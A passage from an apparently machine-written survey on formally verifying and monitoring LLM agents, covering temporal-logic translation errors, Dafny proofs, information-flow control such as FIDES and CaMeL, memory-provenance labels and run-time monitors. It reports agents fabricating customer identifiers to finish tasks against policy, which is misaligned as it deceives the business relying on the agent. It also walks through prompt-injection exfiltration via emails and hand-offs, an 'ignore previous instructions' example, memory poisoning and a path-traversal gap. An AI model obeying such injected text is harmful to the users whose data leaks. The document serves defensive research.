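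Three newer studies give a better picture:

- Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested GPT-4.1 mini on Planetarium and on AutoPlanBench, whose descriptions follow templates. They let the model revise its answer up to twice.
- *LTLGuard* (2026) helps small open models write LTL by restricting their output to valid syntax and showing them similar examples.
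- Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents. Each model translated each requirement five times, and the researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand.

| Source | Language | Model | Correct in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | PDDL | GPT-4o | 24.8% |
| Rosa and colleagues, Planetarium | PDDL | GPT-4.1 mini | 26.7%, or 41.7% with a worked example |
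| Rosa and colleagues, AutoPlanBench | PDDL | GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2%, or 71.4% with a worked example |
| *LTLGuard* | LTL | Mistral-Nemo-12B | 31.4% alone, 67.1% with help |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | LTL | Six models | 63% (GPT-5 mini) to 83% (GPT-5.2) |

Scores depend heavily on the benchmark. The same small model scored about three times as high on AutoPlanBench as on Planetarium without an example. Newcomb and Ochoa's result is the most relevant to safety rules. Leading models have improved since GPT-5.2, so the current success rate is probably higher. But a specification usually has many rules. If each of ten translations independently had an 83 percent chance of being right, all ten would be right about 16 percent of the time.

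The errors were also concentrated in the kinds of requirements that safety rules often contain. Only 17 percent of the formulas were correct for a requirement that allowed a manual override except under two conditions. Another requirement let only the person who started a call talk while everyone else listened, and 27 percent of its formulas were correct, because many covered only the speaker or only the listeners. But all the models always succeeded on a long requirement to retry a failed connection until one of several things happened, probably because its wording closely matched LTL's operators.

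AgentVerify makes it easier to translate requirements into formulas by matching each requirement to one of its 23 templates. When no template fits, it builds a formula from simpler patterns. All six new requirements in its test produced valid formulas, but a valid formula can still have the wrong meaning.

### A valid proof of the wrong rule

Suppose the user tells the planner, "You may invest without asking me, except when the risk is high." A model might translate this as G(¬high → allowed), which means that automatic investing is allowed whenever the risk is not high. This plausible-looking formula places no restriction on high-risk investments. The user meant G(high → ¬allowed). Newcomb and Ochoa found the same mistake in the formulas for the manual override.

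| Risk | Automatic investing | G(¬high → allowed) | G(high → ¬allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Allowed | Holds | Holds |
| Low | Not allowed | Violated | Holds |
| High | Not allowed | Holds | Holds |
| High | Allowed | Holds | Violated |

Suppose the orchestrator allows automatic investing at any level of risk. A model checker searches every state and correctly finds that the first formula holds. A developer who sees this result may believe that high-risk investments wait for the user's approval, when none do. A faster or more thorough checker would return the same result, because the search was complete and the proof is valid. The false assurance may make the system less safe if it leads the developer to drop other safeguards.

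A rule can also hold because the situation it describes never occurs in the model. If the formula refers to "invest" but the model calls the action "purchase", then G(invest → approved) is true of every run. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tests whether a translated formula is a contradiction or is always true. These tests miss the reversed rule about high-risk investments, because some runs satisfy it and others violate it.

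Having another language model review the translation is not reliable either. In Rosa and colleagues' tests, a model acting as critic agreed with human judgment in only 13 of 24 cases and accepted three problems that misrepresented the task. Asking for several translations can help. With five attempts, GPT-5.2 produced at least one correct formula for 93 percent of the requirements, but someone has to recognise a correct one, which takes some knowledge of temporal logic. Newcomb and Ochoa therefore suggest that developers read the model's explanation of each formula, view the formula as a timeline and take special care with "if … then" rules.

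Developers can also test a rule on runs whose correct verdict they already know. A run in which the planner makes a high-risk investment without asking would expose the reversed formula, because the formula would accept that run. Another test is to remove a safeguard from the model and confirm that the checker finds a violation. Doshi and colleagues did this for private data in their first search, which they ran without any rules. Such tests can expose a badly translated rule, but not a hazard that nobody thought of.

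## Limits on actions and data that hold whatever the model outputs

A model checker examines a finite model of the orchestrator, which may behave differently from the deployed program. Moon and Varshney narrow this gap by using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to write the code that carries out the language model's actions, then compiling it to Python. Their approach, called containment verification, limits what an agent can do. A separate method, information-flow control, limits which data can influence an agent's actions and where the agent can send that data.

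### A proof about every possible action

In the Dafny program, the language model appears as a function with no body. The proof checker knows only that this function returns some value of the type `Action`, so the proof has to work for every value of that type. Suppose the financial planner's type has three kinds of action:

- `get_price(fund)`
- `invest(fund, amount)`
- `reply(text)`

The model can output a request to invest any amount in any fund, but not a request to transfer money to another account, because the type has no value for such a transfer. The code either carries out an action, producing an event in the outside world, or rejects it, producing an empty event.

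The proof compares the program with a simpler abstract machine. The planner's abstract machine might keep only a running total, and invest only if the fund is on the approved list and the total stays within $1,000. The theorem has four conditions:

1. Every step of the abstract machine obeys the policy, for every sequence of actions.
2. The program and the abstract machine start in matching states.
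3. Whenever their states match and the program takes a step in response to an action, the abstract machine can respond to the same action with a matching event, and their new states match too.
4. If the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the program's step.

If all four hold, every step of the program obeys the policy, whatever chooses the actions.

The proof is by induction on the steps of an arbitrary run of the program. The run's first state matches the abstract machine's by condition 2. By condition 3, the first step has an abstract counterpart that leads to a matching state, so the condition applies again to the second step, and so on. This produces a run of the abstract machine with the same actions. Every step of that abstract run obeys the policy by condition 1, so every step of the program's run does too, by condition 4. The proof doesn't depend on how the model chooses its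 actions, so a more capable or hostile model doesn't weaken it.

Suppose a programmer forgets to count earlier purchases, and the model outputs two requests to invest $600 each. The program makes both purchases, but the abstract machine must reject the second. Condition 3 therefore fails, and Dafny does not accept the proof.

The theorem doesn't cover effects that bypass the checked interface, and Moon and Varshney's model also leaves out concurrency. If two sub-agents each ran a copy of the planner's code, each could stay within its $1,000 limit, but together they could spend $2,000.

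### The PocketFlow proof

PocketFlow runs a pipeline as a graph of nodes, and the action a node returns determines which node runs next. In the proof, PocketFlow's interface has four types of action. The policy allows the agent to read files only inside its workspace folder, call only tools on a permitted list, and take at most a fixed number of steps.

Moon and Varshney had Claude models write the specifications and proofs for two sample pipelines, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through a pipeline. Writing the specifications and proofs took more computation, at 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run. Both steps happen before deployment, so they don't slow the agent down.

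The published theorem requires every path the agent reads to begin with the workspace folder. The path `/workspace/../private/keys.txt` begins with `/workspace`, but the two dots lead out of the folder. Unless other code resolves such paths first, the agent could read a private file without violating the theorem.

### A safety condition that restricted nothing

The system that generates the proofs puts each specification through three tests before the final check:

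1. The specification must be valid Dafny.
2. The proof must fail once the system strips out most of its content.
3. The proof must fail once a language model inserts a plausible error.

One specification passed all three, and Dafny accepted the proof, although a central safety condition had no effect. The document pipeline was supposed to read only documents on a permitted list. The template for safety conditions had no field for documents, but it had one for tool calls, which required every tool in the list of calls to be permitted. The model that wrote the specification left this list empty because the pipeline made no such calls. With an empty list, the condition held in every run, and nothing restricted which documents the pipeline could read.

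The tests missed this because they alter the part of the proof that connects the program to the abstract machine, not the individual safety conditions. Moon and Varshney propose another test, which would require each such list to be non-empty in at least one reachable state.

The failure occurred in an experiment that let the model see the program's code while writing the safety condition. Normally the model sees only the template and a description of the interface, so that it can't write a condition that merely restates what the program does. Without the code, the model used the tool-call field to represent documents, and the resulting condition did restrict what the agent could read.

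### What one shell command does to the proof

If a developer adds the action `run_command(text)`, which passes any text to the operating system's command line, the agent can reach the bank with a command. The command still goes through the interface and appears as an event, but the rules about funds and amounts apply only to `invest` events. To apply them to commands, the code would have to work out in advance what any command will do, which no program can do in general. The proof remains valid, but the agent can now make investments that it doesn't cover.

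A list of permitted commands gives limited protection when a coding agent can both edit and run a project's tests. Tests are programs, so the agent can use them to run commands that aren't on the list. Agents that need tools such as test runners have to rely mainly on a sandbox. Moon and Varshney conclude that the strength of the guarantee depends on how narrow an interface the framework's developer chooses.

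### Instructions inside data

Even a narrow interface may include an action that can leak data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent is allowed to send email, an injected instruction can make it send sensitive data in a plausible message.

Malicious instructions often reach an agent through a tool. When the agent reads an inbox or a web page, the text enters the model's context alongside the user's request, and nothing reliably separates instructions from material to process. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email contains instructions for the agent to ignore its previous instructions and forward the latest message to an attacker.

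A hidden instruction can still cause an email to be sent even if the agent that reads untrusted data has no email tool. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested a pipeline with a database agent that could only run queries and a notification agent that could send emails and Slack messages. The user asked the pipeline to send Julie a summary of all job applicants' details on Slack, but an instruction to email the same data to an outside address was hidden in the database. The database agent returned the instruction, the orchestrator included it in its request to the notification agent, and the notification agent sent both the Slack message and the email.

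The attacker could influence only the database agent, which had no email tool, but in effect used the notification agent's permission to send email. Permissions that shrink with each delegation don't prevent this, because the notification agent received its task from the orchestrator, not the database agent, and stayed within its own permissions.

### Labels on one email task

Information-flow control attaches labels to data, and code checks them before each tool call. FIDES, a system from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, gives each value two labels. One lists who may read the value, and the other records whether it is trusted, meaning no attacker could have influenced it.

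Suppose two emails about the project have arrived, one from Ana, a colleague, and one from a supplier. Both also went to the manager. A value that comes from several others may go only to people who may read all of them, and it is trusted only if all of them are:

| Value | Who may read it | Trusted |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Anyone | Yes |
| Ana's email | User, manager, Ana | Yes |
| The supplier's email | User, manager, supplier | No |
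| A summary of both emails | User, manager | No |

FIDES could handle the task as follows:

1. The planner, which is the model that chooses the tools, receives the request and asks for the emails.
2. If the planner read the supplier's email, its whole context would become untrusted. The code therefore stores the email as a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, much like HuggingGPT's placeholder.
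3. The planner asks a second model to summarise the emails. This model has no tools, so an instruction in the supplier's email can distort the summary but can't make the model send anything. The code stores the summary as another variable, with the combined labels.
4. The planner asks to send the summary to the manager. The code checks that the planner chose the tool and the recipient in a trusted context, and that the recipient may read the summary. Both are true, so the message goes out.

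If the planner had read the supplier's email and obeyed an instruction to send the summary to an attacker, both checks would have failed. If it had read the email but ignored the instruction, the code would have blocked the legitimate message too, because the planner's context would no longer have counted as trusted.

The check on who may read the data can also block disclosures the user wants. If a third email had gone only to the user, the manager couldn't receive a summary that drew on it. A developer can skip the check when the context is trusted, assuming that the user intends the disclosure, but that would also let through accidental leaks, such as the calendar agent's email that revealed the user's medical appointment to colleagues.

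Some tasks depend on what the data contain, for example "if an email asks for a meeting, add it to my calendar". FIDES can have the second model answer yes or no and show the planner only that answer. A single yes-or-no answer can't carry an instruction, though an attacker may still be able to change the answer.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner could otherwise learn nothing about the screen, so the adapted system lets it read yes-or-no values. A planner that keeps asking about the same hidden value could learn everything in it, since 20 answers are enough to pick out one of about a million possibilities. The system therefore limits the number of calls.

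### What FIDES prevents and what it costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks and a set of injected instructions. The table shows the results with GPT-4o. The last four columns give the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| Planner | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
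| No protection | 152 | 75 | 70 | 99 | 93 |
| Policy checks only | 0 | 37 | 73 | 38 | 20 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59 | 41 | 53 | 48 |

The checks stopped every attack, whether or not data was hidden in variables. Hiding data mainly lets the planner complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise block. On average, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the planner with checks alone, and 16 points more when both used OpenAI's stronger o1 model. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed about half of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for the unprotected planner.

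Many of the failures result from the policy. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also what an attacker who injects instructions wants. Code that checks only labels can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one. A person can sometimes resolve such cases. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), which builds on FIDES, agents ask the user to approve calls that fail a check. They completed as many tasks as an agent without labels, which needed 1.5 to 2.6 times as many approvals.

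Because of two choices by Costa and colleagues, the zeros in the table are better than a deployment might achieve. They marked a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, whereas a developer has to label fields without knowing where attacks will come from. They also removed some cases that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks. It was fair to remove those where the code had blocked the tool call, but in others the attack did alter the text of an answer, although it didn't change the agent's actions or leak data.

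The guarantee assumes that the user's messages, the system prompts and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and that the labels are correct. It also covers only direct flows of data, so an agent's actions can still reveal information. For example, if an agent visits a hospital's website only when an email mentions an appointment, anyone who can see the visit learns something about the email.

Doshi and colleagues propose that every MCP server label each tool with what it can do, whether its data are confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. Code could then block private data from reaching tools that write to outside services, and ask the user when a label is "unsure". A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but an outside server could supply false ones.

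### A plan that untrusted data can't rewrite

FIDES chooses one action at a time. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind also published in 2025, produces the whole plan before any tool runs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. A planning model sees only the user's request and trusted information such as tool descriptions, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the email task, the program might look like this:

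```
emails = read_emails(topic="Project X")
summary = summarise(emails)
send_message(to=manager, message=summary)
```

An interpreter runs the program, and a second model, which has no tools, summarises the email. A hostile email can change the value of `summary`, but it can't add a line to the program. If the program contains an `if` statement, the email may affect which branch runs, but the planning model wrote both branches in advance. The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these labels against a policy before each tool call.

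CaMeL depends on its interpreter to track labels correctly, which the interpreter doesn't always do. Peters-Gill and colleagues report a flaw that another group found. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email says so. If the email doesn't, `urgent` stays "no", and the interpreter may label it as trusted even though its value depends on the email.

CaMeLoT adds a model checker to CaMeL. It translates the planning model's program into a finite-state machine and checks temporal rules before any tool runs. If the program breaks a rule, the planning model receives the counterexample and tries to repair the program. This avoids making tool calls for a plan that CaMeL would block at the last step. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the whole plan, such as "every incident ticket must eventually be resolved or passed on". In a test with seven unsafe plans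 for a security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but Nikolaou and colleagues chose six of the seven rules because CaMeL can't naturally express them.

Some facts, such as who can read a particular file, are unknown until the program runs. CaMeLoT could therefore reproduce only 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo in advance, and it left the other six to CaMeL's checks during the run.

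### Separating instructions from data at each hand-off

All the agents in the job-applicant attack were running CaMeL. The database agent and the orchestrator ran the same programs with and without the attack. The attack succeeded when the orchestrator inserted the summary, which contained the hidden instruction, into its request to the notification agent. CaMeL treats an agent's request as trusted, so the notification agent's planning model read the instruction and wrote a program that carried it out.

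Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness affects every hierarchy of two or more agents in which some tool returns untrusted data. They assume that a user can ask an agent to call one tool and use the result in a call to another, including a call to a sub-agent. Untrusted data can then shape a plan in two ways. If the agent with the untrusted tool has a sub-agent, it can pass the tool's output on as an instruction. If it has only a parent, the parent can receive the output and use it in a second request to the same agent.

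The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each hand-off into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In the applicant example, the orchestrator would write "Send the provided content to Julie on Slack" and attach the summary as a variable. The notification agent's planning model receives the variable's name but not its value. The data keeps its labels when it is handed off.

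The team divided AgentDojo's tools among sub-agents and ran 949 attacks per model in each setup. The table shows how many succeeded:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers switched off all policies on data, so these results measure only whether an attack could change the agents' plans. When each agent used CaMeL, every successful attack came through a hand-off.

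Multi-CaMeL reduced task success more than these attack rates might suggest. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the success rate by about 25 percentage points on average, and by about 14 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most of this loss came from using CaMeL at all, and the separate channel for data added only about 3 points on average. The main cause was that the planning model has to write its program before it sees any results, and some tasks need a step that nobody could have foreseen.

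For GPT-5.5, multi-CaMeL reduced task success without stopping any additional attacks on this benchmark. The argument for using it depends on attacks that the benchmark doesn't include. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who could adapt their methods succeeded at least sometimes against every leading model tested. A company that expects such attackers may accept the lower task success, but it may not be acceptable to a company whose agents read only internal data.

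Multi-CaMeL works for a tree of agents in which each sub-agent has one parent. It doesn't yet cover agents that message each other directly or communicate through shared memory. It also requires every agent to keep instructions and data apart, and an orchestrator can't verify that an outside agent it reaches through A2A does this.

### Hostile entries in stored memory

A label is useful only while it stays attached to the data. An agent might read a supplier's web page that contains a hidden instruction and save a summary in its memory store. Weeks later, another session could retrieve the summary without the page. Ding and colleagues point out that filtering the current prompt doesn't repair this harm, because the hostile content is already in the agent's stored state.

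Signing each entry doesn't help either, because the agent really did write the summary. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, therefore combine signatures with links from each entry to the entries that influenced it. Each entry p has a number, trust(p), that runs from 0 for trusted to 3 for outside content, with 2 for anything derived from an untrusted source. Each link has a strength w between 0 and 1. A new entry c takes the worst number among the parents whose links are stronger than a threshold τ:

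trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

Ouyang and Hou prove that if a chain starts with an untrusted entry and every link is stronger than τ, the last entry is untrusted too. Each such link passes on a number of at least 2, and taking the maximum can't lower that number. For example, a hostile page summarised five times through such links is still untrusted.

The strength of the links is hard to measure. The simplest method gives every retrieved entry a strength of 1. That loses no label as long as the system records every entry the agent used, but it also marks entries that the page barely influenced. Alternatively, a language model can judge the influence. Suppose its scores along a chain of five links are 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the last link doesn't count, so the entry at the end of the chain becomes trusted unless it has a strong link to another parent.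 Raising the threshold makes this failure more likely.

By default, MemLineage also treats an entry with no recorded parents as trusted. If an agent saves a summary without recording its source, hostile content in that summary can look trusted. The same weakness caused MemTX and every alternative to fail in MemTX's hardest tests. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions that rely on such entries, but it also blocks acting on a reminder the user dictated directly, unless the user confirms it again.

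When an agent proposes a sensitive action, MemLineage checks in code where each important argument came from. If an untrusted note supplied the recipient of a payment but a trusted bill lists the right one, MemLineage can replace the recipient and allow the payment. This approach completed 9 of 13 legitimate tasks that mixed trusted and untrusted data, while a rule that blocked every sensitive action in such a context completed none.

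Most of Ouyang and Hou's results come from scripted agents, so they show that the code follows its rules but not how often real attacks succeed. Ouyang and Hou also ran a small test with live models, in which an outside document passed through a stored summary. GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials without protection and in none with MemLineage. With so few trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for the attack success rate with MemLineage extends to 16 percent.

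### Permitted mistakes and false content

Neither kind of limit would stop the planner from buying an approved but volatile fund based on an outdated risk profile. The system trusts the profile because it came from the user, and the profile can carry a valid signature, which confirms who wrote it but not that it is still accurate.

A safe plan can also fail to do the job. Nikolaou and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In 22 of them, both CaMeL and CaMeLoT permitted a plan that didn't achieve what the user wanted.

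False content is harder to exclude. In the email task, the supplier could include an instruction to write an empty summary. The second model might follow it, and FIDES would deliver the empty summary to the right manager without breaking a rule. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could require a message's content to be trusted too. But then the agent couldn't send the manager any summary of the supplier's email, even an accurate one.

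Hiding data from the orchestrator can make accidental errors harder to notice. In several AssetOpsBench runs, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the machine or dates the user had asked about, and returned data for a similar machine or nearby dates instead. An orchestrator that read the reply might have caught the substitution. With CaMeL, the orchestrator had written its program before the reply arrived, and in some runs the program continued with the wrong data.

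## Checking actions while the pipeline runs

Most agents choose each step only after they have the result of the last one, so there is no complete plan to check in advance. A run-time monitor is code between the model and its tools that checks each proposed action just before it runs. It receives the action, its arguments and a record of the run so far. It allows the action, blocks it, replaces it with a permitted one or asks a person to decide.

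### One refund, step by step

Consider a shop whose agent may not issue a refund until it has confirmed the customer's identity. It may seem that the monitor only has to remember whether an identity check has succeeded. But the rule really requires, for every refund, an identity check that came earlier in the run, succeeded, and concerned the customer who placed the order. Here the agent first mistypes the customer's number:

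| Step | Proposed call | Monitor | Result of the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order 17 | Allows | Belongs to customer 204 |
| 2 | Refund order 17 | Blocks: no identity check yet | |
| 3 | Confirm identity of customer 240 | Allows | Confirmed |
| 4 | Refund order 17 | Blocks: wrong customer | |
| 5 | Confirm identity of customer 204 | Allows | Confirmed |
| 6 | Refund order 17 | Allows | Refunded |

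A monitor that stored only "identity confirmed" would have allowed the refund at step 4. To enforce this rule, it must store a list of confirmed customers and the owner of each order. Other rules require more history. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) includes an airline rule that the refund amount must come from an earlier look-up of the reservation, so its monitor also records which results each argument came from.

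The monitor keeps a log of completed calls. When the agent proposes a new call, the monitor adds it, without a result, to a copy of the log and tests every relevant rule. If no rule fails, the call runs and the monitor records the result. Searching the log takes far less time than a model call.

The log has to stay outside the model's context because compaction could remove it from there. The rule also needs a time limit. If a confirmation from last week still counts, the agent could issue a refund to whoever is using the chat today.

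A monitor can check a call only against results that already exist, so the rules in Agent-C, the system presented in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), can refer only to the results of earlier calls. A monitor also can't make an agent act by blocking its calls. If a rule requires the agent to read back every file it writes, the monitor can report at the end that the agent didn't, but it can't make the agent read the file.

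### Rules that people write

AgentSpec, a system from Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, gives developers a small language for such rules. The refund rule could look like this:

```
rule @confirm_before_refund
trigger Refund
check !identity_confirmed
enforce stop
end
```

The `trigger` line names the event that activates the rule, `check` gives the condition for intervening (here, that identity has not been confirmed), and `enforce` gives the response. AgentSpec has four responses: end the run, ask the user, carry out a predefined action, or tell the model which rule it broke and have it choose a corrected action.

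The rule is easy to read, but most of its logic is in `identity_confirmed`, a Python function that receives the user's request and the run so far. If the function only checks whether any identity check has succeeded, the monitor will allow step 4.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec in three settings. A simulated household robot carried out hazardous instructions in nine of ten categories without AgentSpec and in none with it, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. A self-driving system using AgentSpec obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios. In the third test, a coding agent received 750 risky instructions and tried to run 422 programs, of which AgentSpec flagged 333. Most of the programs it didn't flag came from two categories in which the agent hadn't written the flaw it was asked for. The researchers reviewed the flagged programs, found 58 harmless and let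 them run, so a user would have had to deal with some false alarms.

The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested, so the results are optimistic for risks that nobody has described. They also had OpenAI's o1 write rules from a few examples. For the robot, 96 percent of the interventions triggered by o1's rules were correct, but the rules caught only 71 percent of the hazards.

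### A policy proved before deployment

VeriGuard, from Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, has a language model write the monitor. The model receives a request such as "no refund before identity is confirmed" and produces a Python function, the policy, with a list of conditions that it must satisfy. Then VeriGuard refines both in three stages:

1. A model looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them, or chooses the most plausible reading if no user is available.
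2. It writes tests for the policy and corrects the policy until it passes.
3. A program verifier tries to prove that whenever the policy's inputs meet the stated preconditions, its output meets the stated postconditions. If the proof fails, the model uses the error to revise the policy.

At run time, a language model still has to read the agent's data, which may be unstructured text, and fill in the policy's inputs, such as `identity_confirmed`. If a customer writes "I already confirmed my identity with your colleague" and the model enters "true", the proved policy will work as specified but allow a refund that should have been blocked. The proof doesn't cover the model's choice of input values. A monitor that takes its inputs directly from the tool log avoids this problem, but it can't apply rules that depend on what a message means.

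Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents in ten areas such as finance and commerce. With VeriGuard in place, no attack succeeded with any of the four models. When they added VeriGuard's stages one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before the proof stage. The proof may exclude errors that these attacks don't trigger, but the benchmark provides no evidence that it does.

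### Letting a model check the actions

The simplest monitor is another call to a language model to check whether an action follows the rules. Nguyen found in *VerAct* that this reduced performance by 41 percent. Nguyen attributes 62.9 percent of the failures to confusion about time and 33.5 percent to arithmetic. A monitor that makes a timing error might treat an identity check that the agent has only planned as if it had already succeeded. One that makes an arithmetic error might allow purchases of $380, $290 and $340 under a $1,000 limit, although they total $1,010.

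VerAct gives both jobs to a symbolic checker, ordinary code that applies explicit rules to recorded values. The language model only proposes actions. Across 28,080 episodes with four models, this design completed 80.1 percent of tasks and violated no constraints. With guardrails that a model had generated as code, the figure was 15.4 percent. That low figure may not apply to VeriGuard, which also relies on generated code but tests and proves the code before using it.

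Stronger models do not clearly solve the problem. He et al. had Claude Opus 4.6 check each of its own proposed calls against the written policy. With this check, the share of runs free of violations stayed at 82 percent on airline tasks, fell from 88 to 87 percent on retail tasks, and rose from 56 to 70 percent on tasks with files and other office tools. The researchers set the model's reasoning effort to low, and newer models may do better.

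Model judges did much better against attacks. In the VeriGuard tests, a judge with the same information as VeriGuard also stopped every attack, but agents completed fewer tasks with it (68 percent, compared with 85 percent with VeriGuard, for Claude Sonnet 4). Judges may do better against attacks because a malicious instruction usually shows in the proposed action itself, whereas finding a missing identity check means searching a long log for a step that never happened.

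### Counting safe successes

The number of blocked actions doesn't show whether a monitor is useful. The safe success rate is more informative. For n tasks, let sᵢ be 1 if the agent completes task i correctly and 0 otherwise, and let vᵢ be 1 if it breaks at least one rule along the way. Then

safe success rate = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(1 − vᵢ)

Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 15 of them. It fails the other 40, breaking a rule in 10. Its success rate is 60 percent and its safe success rate is 45 percent. The table shows what could happen when the developer adds a monitor that blocks every violation:

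| | Completed | Completed safely | Free of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 60 | 45 | 75 |
| Monitor, and no blocked agent recovers | 45 | 45 | 100 |
| Monitor, and 9 of the 15 agents find a permitted way | 54 | 54 | 100 |
| Monitor, no recovery, and false alarms stop 5 safe tasks | 40 | 40 | 100 |

If a monitor blocks only real violations and doesn't otherwise affect the agent, it can't lower the safe success rate, because it never intervenes in the 45 runs that were already safe. A monitor can lower the rate only through false alarms or side effects, such as extra steps that use up the agent's time. Whether it raises the rate depends on whether agents can still finish the task safely after being blocked.

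### The verifier tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Verifier Tax*, running 2,970 episodes of the airline and retail tasks from tau-bench. They used two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B with a limit of 15 conversational turns and GLM-4-9B with a limit of 30. The simplest agent called tools directly. A second used the same model to plan, act and verify each action, and a third also gave the verifier the company's policy. If the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the last one ran anyway.

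The widely quoted result is that the verifier blocked up to 94 percent of forbidden actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks safely in most settings. The 94 percent is the share of forbidden proposals that the verifier rejected in one setting, GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. The safe success rate was below 5 percent in all but one of the twelve combinations of model, domain and design. It was just as low without a verifier:

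| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed, verifier with policy | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed safely, verifier with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The verifier with the policy did not lower the safe success rate in any of these settings, and it probably raised the rate on airline tasks with GLM-4-9B. However, the study shows that this verifier failed to make unsafe agents safe. Agents with a verifier also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as agents without one.

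Most violations involved invented identifiers. In one retail task, a customer didn't want to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The search returned an account, and the agent completed the task. GPT-OSS-20B used invented or unsupported identifiers in 94 percent of its retail episodes.

Dantas and colleagues attribute the low safe success rate to blocked agents looking for other unsafe routes, such as using a made-up identity. That may happen, but the agent in the John Doe example ran without the verifier, so blocking can't have caused its behaviour. The verifier would probably have allowed the search anyway, because it was instructed to approve all tools that search for data. A simple check in code would be more effective. Sah and colleagues propose rejecting any identifier that doesn't appear in an earlier tool result. For identity searches,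 the check would also have to accept details that the customer has supplied.

Other agents stalled. Sah and colleagues report that in nearly 85 percent of interventions, the agent found no safe alternative and repeated itself or made no progress. More turns would not have helped much. In a separate test on retail tasks, raising the limit from 15 to 30 turns increased GPT-OSS-20B's success rate from 3.2 to 5.2 percent, and raising it to 80 brought no further gain. But blocking can't explain most of the failures, because episodes with a rejection and no tool errors succeeded 18.7 percent of the time, compared with 21.3 percent for episodes with neither.

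### When blocking helps

A monitor can also raise the success rate. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) added four checks in ordinary code to the airline tasks of tau²-bench, the successor to tau-bench. The airline's cancellation tool will cancel any reservation, even when the policy forbids it, without returning an error. In 78 percent of the failures in these tests, the agent left the database in a wrong state with no error message. Blocking a forbidden cancellation keeps the record correct and gives the agent a reason to reconsider.

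With the checks, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. The gain was almost the same in a repeat with 15 new runs per task. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent in a smaller test that was not repeated. On one task, the customer falsely claimed to have booked recently enough to cancel. Agents with the cancellation check handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, because the check used the booking date in the database.

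Nearly all of GPT-4o mini's gain came from that one check, which blocked 161 calls and was right every time. A check on baggage changes blocked 42 calls, 40 of them wrongly. In another task, the agent kept running into the same block and failed all five attempts. The implementation also allows a call if a check crashes, which avoids false alarms but means a bug can let a forbidden action through.

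The same approach brought no gain on eight retail tasks. The retail tools already reject many forbidden calls, so the checks added little. He and colleagues' tests of AgentSpec fit this explanation. AgentSpec raised the safe success rate of three of four models on airline tasks and lowered it for all four on retail tasks. Most of the retail declines were under two percentage points, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 46.5 to 37.7 percent. These results are the closest thing to a replication of the verifier tax, and they suggest that the effect depends on the tools as well as the model.

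### Recovering from a block

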